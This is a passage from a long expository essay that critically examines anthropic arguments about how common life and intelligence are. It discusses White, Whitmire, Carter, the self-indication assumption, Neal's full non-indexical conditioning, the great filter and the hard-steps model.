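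Knab (2016), in *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake*, sets out White's argument before attacking it. The argument starts from the theorem that evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis only if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is false than when it is true, so improbability alone is not enough. White imagines finding pebbles on a beach. If they lie scattered about, their exact arrangement was extremely improbable, but no other theory made it more probable, so we attribute it to chance. If they get steadily smaller towards the water, we suspect that waves have sorted them, since physical forces often produce such simple patterns. If they form a smiling stick figure, we suspect that a person arranged them.

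Does life resemble the scattered pebbles or one of the patterns? Most scientists do not take seriously the idea that somebody arranged it on purpose. That leaves blind physical laws, which might have made some combinations of molecules more likely than others. White sees no reason why they should have favoured the combinations that lead to living things. The fact that we find living things marvellous does not make physical laws any more likely to produce them.

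White compares the situation to a huge lottery. Suppose it has a million tickets and number 481,516 wins. If the draw was fair, the chance of that was one in a million. If somebody rigged it, but we have no idea which ticket they favoured, the chance was also one in a million, so the result gives us no reason to suspect rigging. In the same way, he argues, the existence of life gives us no reason to doubt that it arose by chance, and we should be content to regard it as an extremely improbable "happy accident".

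The weaker of Knab's two replies is that repetition can be evidence of a blind bias. The probability of one head is 1/2 both for a fair coin and for a natural disc of metal from a crack in the Earth's crust, whose weighting could be anything. Two heads in a row have a probability of 1/4 with the coin and 1/3 with the disc, so they are evidence for the disc, even though we had no reason to think that it favoured heads. Knab argues that self-copying molecules contain the same kind of repetition, and gives the example of DNA, which uses a few components over and over. White had denied that the molecular parts form a simple repetitive pattern. DNA is also a doubtful example, because it is the product of billions of years of evolution and may look very little like whatever first copied itself.

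The better reply starts from the premise that life is no evidence against chance. Imagine a die with a quintillion (10^18) sides that is either fair or loaded so that it always lands on one particular number. We don't know which. Someone rolls it once and gets 42. Knab gives the fair die the same prior probability as each of the quintillion loaded ones, so after the roll it is a quintillion times more probable that the die always lands on 42 than that it is fair. The roll is still no evidence against fairness, because the probability that the die is fair is as tiny as it was before. The roll ruled out every loaded die except the one that always lands on 42, and all their probability shifted to that one.

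Knab's prior gives the fair die a low probability. A prior more favourable to White gives the fair die 50% and divides the other 50% equally among the loaded dice. After the die lands on 42, the chance that it is fair is still 50%, as White would say. But the chance that it always lands on 42 has risen from one in two quintillion to 50%, which is an excellent reason to examine the die. White's argument shows that the result may leave the probability of chance unchanged, but it doesn't follow that we should be content with chance, because that depends on how probable chance was to begin with.

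Both of them, though, assume that the same observers could have seen a different result. Carter's point applies here as well. Suppose that people in far more than a quintillion rooms each roll an identical die, and that you wake up only if the die in your room lands on 42. Somebody will almost certainly wake up if the dice are fair, and certainly will if they always land on 42. Waking up to a 42 then gives you no reason to think the dice are loaded rather than fair, and Knab's large shift in favour of necessity disappears.

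Our existence stops being evidence that life is likely only if there are enough places where life could have started. Knab cites the biochemist Christian de Duve, who put the probability of life arising by chance at less than one in 10^300. With 4 × 10^21 planets in habitable zones, the expected number of planets with life in the observable universe would then be below 10^-278. If the observable universe is all there is, the selection effect cannot make a chance origin with those odds plausible. Anyone who had given even one chance in a trillion to the idea that ordinary chemistry makes life likely should now find that idea far more believable than a chance origin. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins, one of the people White criticises, allows a theory of life's origin to assume some luck but not too much, and he is right on that point. How much luck a theory can assume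 depends on the number of places where life could start. Odds of one in 10^20 are within the limit, but odds of one in 10^300 would require a universe vastly larger than the part we can see.

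## The view that life on Earth counts as ordinary evidence

Carter gave life on Earth a likelihood of 1 under every theory of how easily life begins. In *Abiogenesis* (Whitmire 2022), the astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire argues that Carter judged the likelihood too late, since any result is certain once it has happened. He proposes asking how probable life on Earth was under each theory before it began. Life on Earth would then favour the theory that life begins easily, as a run of heads favours the theory that a coin has heads on both sides. His argument is about life, not intelligence, so p here is the chance that a suitable place produces life.

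### The problem of old evidence

Whitmire takes his diagnosis from the philosopher Clark Glymour. As Glymour (1980) observed in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, scientists often support new theories with facts that everybody already knows. Copernicus relied on observations that astronomers had made over thousands of years. In 1915 Einstein argued for his general theory of relativity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Other physicists found this very persuasive, but Bayes' theorem seems to make it worthless. If they were already certain of the evidence E, its probability was 1, and so was its probability given any theory T. Then:

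P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

The posterior equals the prior, so the old evidence has done nothing for the new theory.

Whitmire illustrates the problem with a coin that has landed heads three times in a row. It is either fair or two-headed, and the two possibilities were equally probable to begin with. We already know about the heads, so we might give them a probability of 1 on both hypotheses and conclude that the coin still has a 50% chance of being fair. This is plainly wrong. Before the tosses, the chance of three heads was 1/8 with a fair coin and 1 with a two-headed one, so the probability that the coin is fair should fall to

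(1/8) / (1/8 + 1) = 1/9

Glymour accepted this remedy for coins but doubted that it would work for real science, so Whitmire is wrong to write that Glymour recommends it for old evidence in general. A coin toss is a single event with an obvious "before", whereas astronomers became sure of the oddity in Mercury's orbit gradually, through calculations in the mid-nineteenth century, around 1890 and in 1912. Nobody can say which of their earlier opinions Einstein's contemporaries should have gone back to. Glymour thought it more promising to say that physicists did learn something new in 1915, namely how the theory and the old fact were connected. Eva and Hartmann write in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that philosophers have since proposed many solutions, none of them definitive.

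Nobody has ever been in a position to doubt that there is life on Earth, but that doesn't rule out the remedy, because Whitmire doesn't need anyone's past opinion. A theory of how life begins implies some chance that a planet like the early Earth would produce it, whether or not anyone was there to estimate that chance. Whitmire is right that we can use this number, but he needs to show that it is the likelihood of *our* evidence.

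### Earth before life began

Whitmire argues that before life began, nothing set Earth apart from other lifeless planets of the same kind. We can therefore treat it as a typical member of that group, and the selection effect disappears. The likelihood of life on Earth is then p, as on the fair-sample view, and life here is equally strong evidence that life is common.

Whitmire's main support for this is an analogy with conception. Suppose you want to know whether your parents were using contraception when they conceived you. Following Carter, you might say that you exist either way, so both likelihoods are 1 and your existence tells you nothing. Whitmire instead supposes that a couple has a 0.85 chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 0.01 chance with it. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the probability that your parents used no contraception is

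0.85 / (0.85 + 0.01) = 0.99

Daniel Whitmire says in the University of Arkansas' *New Theory Concludes That the Origin of Life on Earth-Like Planets Is Likely* that his own existence "is old evidence and must be treated as such", and that life on Earth is "the same thing".

The 0.99 is correct, but the reasoning behind it does not carry over to planets. In a year, a thousand couples who use contraception might conceive 10 children, and a thousand who don't might conceive 850. About 99% of the children would then have parents who didn't use contraception. The inference works because both kinds of couple live in the same world and most children come from one kind. Theories about the origin of life disagree about all suitable planets at once, rather than describing two kinds of planet that exist side by side.

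Suppose that there are a billion couples, and that either all of them use contraception or none of them do. In a year they conceive 10 million children if they all use it and 850 million if none do. Every child in either world will find that it exists. A child could conclude that it is probably in the world without contraception because more children exist there, but that reasoning relies on the self-indication assumption, which needs a separate defence that the age of the evidence does not provide.

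Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, restates the analogy in roughly this form, using the hypothesis that conception is easy for humans in general. This version matches the theories about life more closely, but the answer is no longer obvious, so the analogy now gives his view little support.

### Why an earlier date doesn't help

In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys (2007) blames Glymour's problem on careless notation. Every probability depends on what we take as given. If B is everything we know apart from E, the probability of E given B can have any value, depending on the theories we are considering. The probability of E given both B *and E* is always 1, but this shows only that we can't use the same evidence twice.

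Jefferys imagines Glymour explaining the theories to a friend, Tom, who shares Glymour's priors but has never heard about Mercury's orbit. Tom works out what he would conclude from each possible observation, then hears about Mercury and updates. He and Glymour now know the same things, so they ought to reach the same conclusion, even though the evidence is new only to Tom. A colleague of Jefferys said that in probability theory, as in logic, time plays "no role whatsoever".

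This helps Whitmire in one way, because it means that life on Earth can be evidence however long we have known about it. It also means that judging a likelihood from an earlier date doesn't change it if we take the same things as given. Carter's likelihood is 1 because he takes it as given that somebody exists and looks first at their own planet. It is 1 at any date, just as we can know before setting a mousetrap that anything it catches will be a mouse. Whitmire gets a different number because he drops Carter's condition.

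A variation on the coin example shows the difference between the two. A hundred people each toss a coin three times. Their coins are either all fair or all two-headed, with equal probability. The organiser has promised to send you the name of somebody who got three heads, if anybody does, and a name arrives. The chance that a name would arrive was 100% if the coins were two-headed and 1 - (7/8)^100, or 99.9998%, if they were fair. The probability that the coins are fair therefore stays at almost exactly 50%.

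Those likelihoods are early enough to satisfy Whitmire. Before the tosses, the person named was also a typical member of the hundred, with a 1/8 chance of three heads if the coins were fair. But 1/8 is the wrong likelihood to use, because the organiser picked that person for getting three heads and would have sent you another name if someone else had got them.

The more people toss coins, the more selection weakens the evidence. If only one person tosses a coin, the chance of receiving a name is 1/8 if the coin is fair, and the probability that it is fair is 1/9, as in Whitmire's calculation. With five people, the chance of receiving a name is 49% if the coins are fair, and the probability that they are fair is 33%.

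*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) describes a case like the single coin. There is one universe, and it produces observers with some unknown probability. An observer there learns something about that probability from its own existence, even though it could never have observed its own nonexistence. This matches the formula for at least one success, 1 - (1 - p)^N, which equals p when there is only one place (N = 1). Whitmire's likelihood would therefore be right if Earth were the only place where life could have begun.

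His defenders could still object that nobody sent us the name of a planet; we live on this one, and it might have stayed lifeless. This objection is serious, but it depends on what our evidence is, not on how long we have had it.

### Can our existence be evidence at all?

Whitmire draws support from a dispute about physics. Several constants of nature seem to have values in the narrow ranges that allow life, which some people take as evidence that there are many universes with different constants. Whitmire cites Stephen Leeds's *Juhl on many worlds* (2007) for the claim that the life-friendly constants are old evidence and so cannot support the many-universes hypothesis. He sides instead with Cory Juhl, whose *Fine-tuning and old evidence* (2007) appeared in the same issue of *Noûs*. Juhl points out that our existence is evidence against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life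 on Earth a million years ago, or that a pandemic wiped out humanity a thousand years ago.

Carter's supporters can accept both of Juhl's examples. Either disaster would have made it impossible for us to be here now, but if life is very rare, there could still be a few planets with observers, who would all find life at home. Juhl's examples refute the claim that our existence can never be evidence for anything, but they don't show that it is evidence of how common life is.

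*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) notes that selection explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why there are any observers. Our existence therefore does count as evidence, as Whitmire argues, but only against theories that make observers unlikely to arise anywhere. Carter's argument already allows this exception.

### The two timescales

Whitmire also argues for considering only two hypotheses. The average time life takes to begin depends mainly on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, and so on nuclear physics and gravity. If two times have unrelated causes, there is no reason to expect them to be similar, and one will probably be much longer than the other. Carter had used the same assumption in a separate argument about intelligence.

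Whitmire tests the rule on the half-lives of about 3,000 kinds of radioactive atom. Only 38 of them, or 1.3%, fall between a tenth of a year and ten years, within a factor of ten of Earth's orbital period. The share within a factor of ten is 6% for the 1.3-second rotation of the first pulsar discovered, and 0.5% for the Sun's 230-million-year orbit around the Galaxy. He concludes that the rule is right about 97% of the time.

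That leaves the hypotheses that life usually begins in much less time than a planet stays habitable ("easy") and that it would usually need much longer ("hard"). If life has the same chance of beginning each year, the probability that it begins during a habitable period of length T is 1 - e^(-T/τ), where τ is the average wait. This is 99.995% if the habitable period is ten times the average wait, and 9.5% if the average wait is ten times the habitable period. Whitmire therefore takes the likelihood of life on Earth to be about 1 under the easy hypothesis and less than 0.1 under the hard one. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the easy hypothesis is more than 1 / (1 + 0.1), which he rounds to 0.91. The Bayes factor is above 10, which counts as strong evidence on a common scale.

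In his earlier paper, he mistakenly used these numbers as *priors*, giving the easy hypothesis a prior close to 1 and the hard one a tiny prior, and found that the easy hypothesis was almost certain. He had confused the probability that life begins if the easy hypothesis is true with the probability that the easy hypothesis is true, so he had assumed his conclusion. In the 2025 paper, he acknowledges the error and treats the numbers as likelihoods.

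After the correction, the case for easy origins depends entirely on the likelihoods, which Carter disputes. The timescale argument gives us reason to think the two times are very different, but no reason to think the wait for life is the shorter one. If Carter is right that both likelihoods are 1, equal priors remain equal.

Whitmire also treats selection effects inconsistently. He declines to count life's early appearance on Earth as evidence that life starts easily, because intelligence took so long to evolve that observers would have to find an early start even if life rarely begins. That is a selection effect, and the early start is old evidence too. If judging the likelihood as it stood before life began removed the selection effect from the fact *that* life arose here, it should also remove it from the fact that life arose early.

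### Baak and Snoek's lower limit

Baak and Snoek accept Whitmire's argument and apply it to the Drake equation. They point out that the equation estimates the number of all civilisations, so humanity belongs in the count. Let n be the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe that are sending detectable signals now. This is smaller than the expected number of intelligent species that ever arise, because some will have stopped sending signals and others will never have sent any.

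The chance of at least one such civilisation is 1 - e^(-n). To find their limit, they ask how small n would have to be for this chance to fall to 5%:

1 - e^(-n) = 0.05
n = -ln(0.95) = 0.051

If n were below 0.051, more than 95 out of every 100 reruns of the universe's history would have no civilisation sending signals today. They therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that n is at least that large. Scaling by the number of stars gives a lower limit of 8 × 10^-13 for our Galaxy.

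They present this as a consequence of Whitmire's argument, but they do not use his likelihood. If Earth were a typical young planet, as he says, we would have one trial and one success, and the same 95% test would put the chance that such a planet now has a civilisation sending signals at 0.05 or more. If all 60 billion habitable-zone planets in our Galaxy were of that kind, we should expect at least three billion such civilisations here, about 4 × 10^21 times Baak and Snoek's limit for the Galaxy.

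They get their far more modest figure by asking only whether a civilisation arose *somewhere* in the observable universe. Carter's supporters can accept that likelihood, because it allows for the fact that observers will find themselves wherever a civilisation arose. Brewer and colleagues use a likelihood of the same form and take it to confirm Carter's conclusion. The limit therefore doesn't support Whitmire over Carter.

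Baak and Snoek's other main figure is a 42% chance of a second civilisation, given a first, if n is 1. They regard n = 1 as a conservative baseline because if you see one event, the expected number is probably 1 or more. But their likelihood, 1 - e^(-n), keeps rising as n grows, so it doesn't favour 1 over larger values. The best-fitting value would be 1 if we knew that there was *exactly* one civilisation, since the chance of exactly one, ne^(-n), is highest at n = 1. Nobody has searched the observable universe thoroughly enough to know that. The 42% figure is correct if n is 1, but we have no particular reason to think that it is.

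### Testing the cut-off

To show what difference their limit makes, Baak and Snoek rebuild a model by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. In the model, each factor in the Drake equation has a range of possible values, and each of many random draws from these ranges produces a value of n. In Baak and Snoek's version, 26% of the draws give an n below 1 for the observable universe. When they delete every draw with n below 0.051, this share falls to 2.4%. The share of draws with fewer than one expected civilisation in our Galaxy falls from 48% to 32%.

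Deleting draws is a crude way to update. Bayes' theorem would weight each draw by its likelihood, 1 - e^(-n). The cut-off discards a draw with n = 0.050 but keeps one with n = 0.052 at full weight, although the probability of our existence is about 5% under both.

Balbi and Lingam use the weighting method to study life in our Galaxy, and their results depend heavily on the prior. With a log-uniform prior and ten habitable planets, they find with 95% confidence that p is above 1.5%. With ten million planets, this lower bound drops to one in ten million. Their pessimistic prior gives a bound of a few times 10^-15 in either case, barely above the lowest value the prior allows.

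We can estimate how weighting would change Baak and Snoek's result. For the share of draws below 1 to fall from 26% to 2.4%, about 24% of the original draws must lie below the cut-off of 0.051 and about 1.8% between the cut-off and 1. If the draws in this region are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, weighting leaves only about 0.7% of the probability on values of n below 1. For the Galaxy, the figure would be about 30% instead of 32%. The cut-off understates the strength of the evidence in this model because it gives full weight to all the draws between 0.051 and 1, although their average likelihood is only about 25%. Most of the draws it deletes would have had almost no weight anyway.

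With a different prior, a cut-off could go badly wrong in the other direction. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure that n is 0.05 and gives the remaining 0.01% to the theory that n is 1,000. The cut-off would delete the first theory and leave them certain of the second. Weighting multiplies the first theory's probability by 0.049 and the second's by 1, then rescales, so the person should still be 99.8% sure that n is 0.05. An event with a 5% chance under a theory is mildly surprising, and should not by itself overturn a very confident opinion.

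Baak and Snoek say their result makes it unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. The better method supports the same conclusion for this model, but the model was already optimistic before they took humanity into account, with n above 1 in 74% of the draws. In most of the other draws, n was so low that our existence would have been extremely improbable.

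## The view that our own existence favours many observers

A child who argues that contraception must be rare, because more children would then exist, is relying on the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, state this rule in order to attack it. Given that you exist, and other things being equal, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do. In its exact form, the rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts:

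P(n observers exist | I exist) ∝ n × P(n observers exist)

If two theories are otherwise equally plausible, but one predicts a thousand observers and the other a million, the second is a thousand times more probable under the self-indication assumption (SIA).

If intelligent species have about the same average population on every theory, the number of observers is proportional to the expected number of species, Np. Among theories that agree about N, SIA therefore multiplies the probability of each value of p by p. A fair draw would do the same, so SIA gives the optimistic figures of the fair-sample view without assuming that anyone picked Earth at random. SIA also gives twice the weight to a theory with twice as many suitable planets, whereas a success at one randomly chosen place is no evidence of how many places there are.

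Carter's supporters think our existence gives us no reason to favour a p of one in ten over a p of 10^-20, or the reverse, whereas under SIA it favours one in ten by 10^19 to 1.

### Why existing might be evidence

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) defends SIA with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms and haven't yet seen its number. Under SIA, the chance of tails is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. Opponents say it is still 50%, because the coin was fair and there would be people in rooms either way.

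Olum compares God's coin toss with two experiments on people who already exist. In one, the experimenter draws volunteers at random from a large pool, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. Everybody agrees that a volunteer who gets drawn should be 99% confident of tails. In the other, the experimenter has decided to include you whatever the coin shows, and fills the remaining rooms with other people, so you learn nothing about the coin from being there. Olum thinks God's coin toss is like the random draw, because everyone in the rooms has the same information and can reason in the same way. At most ten people could have had a guaranteed place, so if there are a thousand, almost none of them had one. You could keep the chance of tails at 50% only if you believed that God was bound to create you in particular.

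*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* puts the same idea more simply: a universe with more people is more likely to contain any particular person. The weak point is the comparison with a pool of volunteers. Unlike volunteers who aren't drawn, people whom God never creates don't exist, and it is not obvious that existing is a kind of luck that they missed.

Olum has another argument, which doesn't need a pool. Suppose a coin toss produces ten billion people on tails and some smaller number, which you know, on heads. If heads produces nobody, you can be certain that the coin landed tails. Under SIA, the probability of heads shrinks smoothly towards zero as the number of people it would produce shrinks. SIA's opponents keep it at 50% down to one person, then drop it to zero. This jump looks odd for coins, but it is less of a problem for planets, because Carter's likelihood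 doesn't have one. The chance that a universe has any observers falls gradually as the expected number drops below one.

SIA also cancels the *doomsday argument*, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because we would be surprisingly early if trillions more people followed. A future with a thousand times as many people makes our early place in history a thousand times less probable, but SIA gives that future a thousand times more weight to begin with. Many people find the doomsday argument absurd and regard avoiding it as SIA's greatest attraction. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* contends that every rival view has to accept the doomsday argument.

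### Using everything you remember

The statistician Radford Neal gets almost the same results without a special rule about existence. His paper *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) starts from the ordinary principle that you should use all your evidence. When it is unclear which facts matter, he says, you should include everything you remember, even the name of a kindergarten teacher, because irrelevant facts do no harm. Your evidence is then that *somebody with exactly your memories exists*. Neal calls this method *full non-indexical conditioning* (FNC). It is "non-indexical" because it leaves out information that you would need words like "I" or "here" to express, such as the fact that the person with those memories is you.

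Neal imagines an experiment with anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, each number being equally likely beforehand. You are one of the subjects. Each subject has a minute chance, ε, of matching you in every respect, including age, hair colour and taste in music. With n subjects, the chance that one of them matches you is very close to nε. Given that a matching subject exists, the probability of each n is therefore proportional to n, which makes 20 subjects twenty times as likely as one.

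For planets, let ε be the chance that an intelligent species, once it has arisen, includes somebody with exactly your memories. Then:

P(somebody with my memories exists) = 1 - (1 - pε)^N ≈ Npε

This is the formula for at least one success, with pε in place of p. The chance that at least one *species* exists levels off once Np is well above 1, but the chance that somebody exists with exactly your memories keeps rising in proportion to Np, because ε is so small that Npε stays far below 1. Neal estimates that a human brain could have any of about 10^(30 billion) different sets of memories, while a generous estimate of the number of people who could ever live in the observable universe is only 10^42.

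FNC does not need a reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. SIA requires a decision about who counts as an observer, and Neal uses the theory that bacteria are intelligent to show the trouble this can cause. Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans, so SIA first makes this theory 10^21 times more probable. A second step is needed to cancel this increase, based on the fact that an intelligent being would be very unlikely to be human if the theory were true. FNC does not raise the theory's probability at all, because intelligent bacteria would not make it any more likely that somebody has your memories.

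SIA and FNC both very strongly favour high values of p. A log-uniform prior from 10^-40 to 1 gives a 7.5% chance that p is above one in a thousand. Updating on our existence in Carter's way raises this to about 14%. SIA and FNC make the distribution uniform, as a fair draw would, which raises the chance to 99.9%. The lower end of the prior hardly matters. If it were 10^-1000, the chance would rise from 0.3% to the same 99.9%. If p were one in a thousand, our Galaxy would have produced some 60 million intelligent species.

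Brewer and colleagues do this calculation separately for the chance that life arises and the chance that life leads to conscious observers, and find that each is 99.9% likely to be above one in a thousand. The product of the two chances is then 99.2% likely to be above one in a thousand. They regard this result as a reason to reject FNC. They imagine a woman who has spent her whole life in a prison cell and concludes, from her existence alone, that the Milky Way has many planets with life. Their own method adds a term for which observer she turns out to be, and this removes the effect.

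### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom devised the best-known objection to SIA, a thought experiment in which physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that seem equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. A simple experiment will decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists that "it is completely unnecessary for you to do the experiment", because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely to be true.

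Bostrom and Ćirković add a version in which both theories describe a universe of the same size, but one makes observers a trillion times denser, which is closer to a disagreement about p. The physicists offer the philosopher a bet in which they pay him a thousand dollars if the experiment favours the crowded theory, and he pays them ten thousand if it favours the sparse one. He accepts, and loses when the result favours the sparse theory. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, so he still thinks the sparse theory has only about one chance in a million of being true, and he gladly takes the same bet on a repeat of the experiment.

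The philosopher looks foolish partly because Bostrom and Ćirković wrote the story so that he loses. If SIA is correct, a philosopher in his position would almost always win. Evidence can also change his mind. If the errors in the experiments are independent, a second defeat would bring him to even odds, and a third would make him nearly certain he had been wrong. Still, few people would want to do cosmology his way, because knowing that he exists makes him so confident that he needs two clear experimental results to become as open-minded as the physicists were at the start.

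Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories were equally plausible beforehand. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) quotes him as saying, "It seems hard to have such fantastic confidence that a theory is wrong", but he thinks we have to accept such confidence. He also suggests that the theories might not start out equally plausible. If a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if the stranger promises ten million. So you must think the promise becomes less credible at least as fast as the payment grows. Perhaps theories of the universe should also lose credibility in proportion to the size of the universe they describe, which would cancel the effect of SIA.

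Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer simple theories, not small universes, and that most cosmologists readily accept an enormous or infinite one. A penalty on size also doesn't help with their second story, where both universes are equally large. Olum could penalise theories for the number of observers instead, but SIA would then have no effect, including on our estimate of p.

Neal defends the philosopher only where the theories differ in the density of observers. Suppose every star has a few intelligent beings living in its atmosphere, and their number does not depend on how common life is on planets. The beings in our Sun discover that one of its planets has an intelligent species. Their existence did not depend on ours, so for them Earth is a random sample of planets, and our presence is strong evidence that planets with intelligent species are common. They then tell us everything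 they know, and we do the same. Two parties with the same information ought to agree, so we too should think such planets are common.

SIA's opponents can avoid this conclusion by saying that the star-beings should first have favoured theories on which planets with people are rare, because those theories make a randomly chosen observer more likely to be a star-being. This cancels the evidence from Earth. Neal admits that this reply is consistent, but points out that it is another form of the doomsday argument. It also makes our opinion about planets depend on how many beings live in stars, which seems irrelevant. He has no similar defence for theories that differ in the size of the universe. He only doubts that anyone knows how to assign prior probabilities to such theories, and so doubts that the philosopher's conclusion shows much.

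Those who accept SIA must therefore be nearly certain, on very little evidence, that the universe is crowded, while those who reject it have to explain why a person's existence is not evidence for theories that made it more likely. They also need another answer to the doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković believe they have one, in a theory on which the doomsday argument depends on assumptions about our place in the world that we are free to reject. For the question of how common intelligence is, SIA's problem seems more serious, because its huge Bayes factors overwhelm almost anything biologists might learn about p, although the star-beings example shows that SIA isn't simply a mistake.

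### The silent sky

If our Galaxy has produced 60 million intelligent species, it is strange that we have seen no sign of any others. Neal thinks a species spreading at 1% of the speed of light could reach most of the Galaxy in about 10 million years, a small fraction of the Galaxy's age. Anyone who accepts SIA or FNC therefore needs to explain why we don't see the others.

FNC itself supplies part of the answer, because your memories include never having heard of any extraterrestrials. Somebody with those memories can exist only if no other species settled Earth before humans evolved or has made itself known since. Let V be the number of places near enough and old enough for a species there to have done this, and f the chance that a species there would have done it. The expected number of such species is fpV, and the chance that there were none is e^(-fpV). Up to a constant factor, each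 value of p then gets the weight

p × e^(-fpV)

The weight rises with p until fpV reaches 1, then falls. Suppose V is all 60 billion habitable-zone planets in our Galaxy and f is 1%. The most favoured value of p is then about 1.7 × 10^-9, which would mean roughly a hundred intelligent species in the Galaxy's history. We would expect to notice one of them on average, but the chance of noticing none would be 37%, so it would not be very surprising that we have noticed none.

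We don't know f, and SIA also shifts our estimate of it towards small values, because a smaller f lets the Galaxy hold more species without any of them disturbing us. An f of one in a million allows ten thousand times as many species as an f of 1%, so SIA raises its odds relative to 1% by a factor of ten thousand. This is bad news if f is small because intelligent species tend to destroy themselves or can never travel between stars, since the same would probably apply to us.

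Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, turned this into an argument about our future. It uses the economist Robin Hanson's idea of the *great filter*, which is whatever prevents dead matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. Hanson's *Very Bad News* explains Grace's argument with three possible worlds of three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and just before space colonisation in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third. Three of the five planets at our stage are therefore in the third world, so SIA raises the probability of that world from 1/3 to 3/5. Hanson wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival.

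With realistic numbers, the effect is far larger. If the Galaxy has had 60 million intelligent species and none spread through it, the chance that a species at our stage will do so is unlikely to be much above one in 60 million. Without SIA, the silence would be much less worrying. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites an estimate that scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude, so the silence could easily be because life hardly ever begins. SIA all but rules out that explanation, leaving obstacles ahead of us as the explanation for the silence.

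Grace's argument assumes that many species reached our stage long enough ago to have spread by now. If intelligence had appeared all over the Galaxy at about the same time, nobody would have arrived yet, even without a filter. The obstacle could also be the difficulty of travel between stars rather than extinction. Neal's own calculation leads to fairly mild pessimism. He splits f into several independent factors, such as the chance that a civilisation avoids destroying itself, and looks at one with an average prior probability of 11.1%. This falls to between 8.9% and 9.7%, depending on V. The shift is small because his prior for f spans only about three orders of magnitude, and because the reduction in f is spread over several uncertain factors.

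The conclusion does not depend entirely on SIA. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), examines three principles, at most one of which can be right. It finds that SIA and FNC both reliably increase the expected risk of extinction, and that the third, the self-sampling assumption, often does too.

Some supporters of SIA use a stranger argument, based on simulations, to avoid the conclusion of doom. A civilisation that got past every obstacle could run computer simulations containing vast numbers of people with experiences like ours. SIA would then favour worlds with such civilisations, and would suggest that we are among the simulated people. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations of this kind. The argument relies on the same reasoning as the presumptuous philosopher's, and anyone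 who found that reasoning hard to accept in cosmology will probably find it just as hard to accept here.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) considers civilisations that prevent others from arising. In its model, a few galaxies release something, such as self-copying space probes, that spreads in all directions and leaves every region it reaches without observers like us. If it travels at a tenth of the speed of light, it would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million, or one star in 10^17, had ever released it. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

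Kipping assumes that observers arise at a rate proportional to λ, the rate at which galaxies release such things. The fraction of the universe still empty of them is e^(-kλ), where k depends on their speed and on when the first ones set out, so SIA gives each λ the weight λ × e^(-kλ). This has the same form as Neal's weight and is highest when kλ is 1, with 63% of the universe filled. Kipping concludes that SIA lends some support to the idea that these things exist. SIA predicts a crowded universe, but we see nobody, so something must be keeping the number of observers down. He notes that the cause could be something other than these things.

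This may not explain the silence in the way SIA's supporters need. If every intelligent species released such probes, and the probes had filled half the universe at a tenth of the speed of light, p would be about 5 × 10^-17, assuming 0.2 habitable-zone planets per star. We would then almost certainly be alone in our Galaxy, which would explain the silence, but SIA favours a crowded Galaxy. If only one species in a trillion released probes, they would still have filled half the universe, but our Galaxy could have had about three million intelligent species. SIA would favour this second theory by a trillion to one, and its supporters would still have to explain why we have not noticed any of those species.

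## The view that Earth's timetable points to rare intelligence

Brandon Carter thought we can learn a good deal from when we appeared, but almost nothing from the fact that we exist. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce humans, and the Sun can burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years. Carter found it remarkable that these times are so close, because they have unrelated causes. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.

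Nobody can calculate how long evolution usually takes to produce an intelligent species on a planet like ours. Carter considered three possibilities: that it usually takes far less time than the planet's star allows, about the same time, or far more. He set aside a close match as an unlikely coincidence, and Whitmire later made the same assumption about the origin of life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have arrived much earlier. If the average wait were 100 million years and the chance of success were the same every year, only about four planets in 10^18 would still lack an intelligent species after 4 billion years.

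If intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star allows, most planets never produce it. The few that do are as likely to produce it late in the available time as early, so its appearance after 4 billion years out of 10 would be quite ordinary. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably "exceedingly rare", even if places as suitable as Earth are common.

### The hard-steps model

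Carter supposed that a planet must pass through a series of evolutionary changes before it has an intelligent species. A *hard step* is a change that would take, on average, much longer than the planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares a step to throwing two sixes in a row, which takes 42 throws on average. This is easy if there is time for hundreds of throws and hard if there is time for only a dozen. The model leaves out easy steps because they are almost certain to happen in time.

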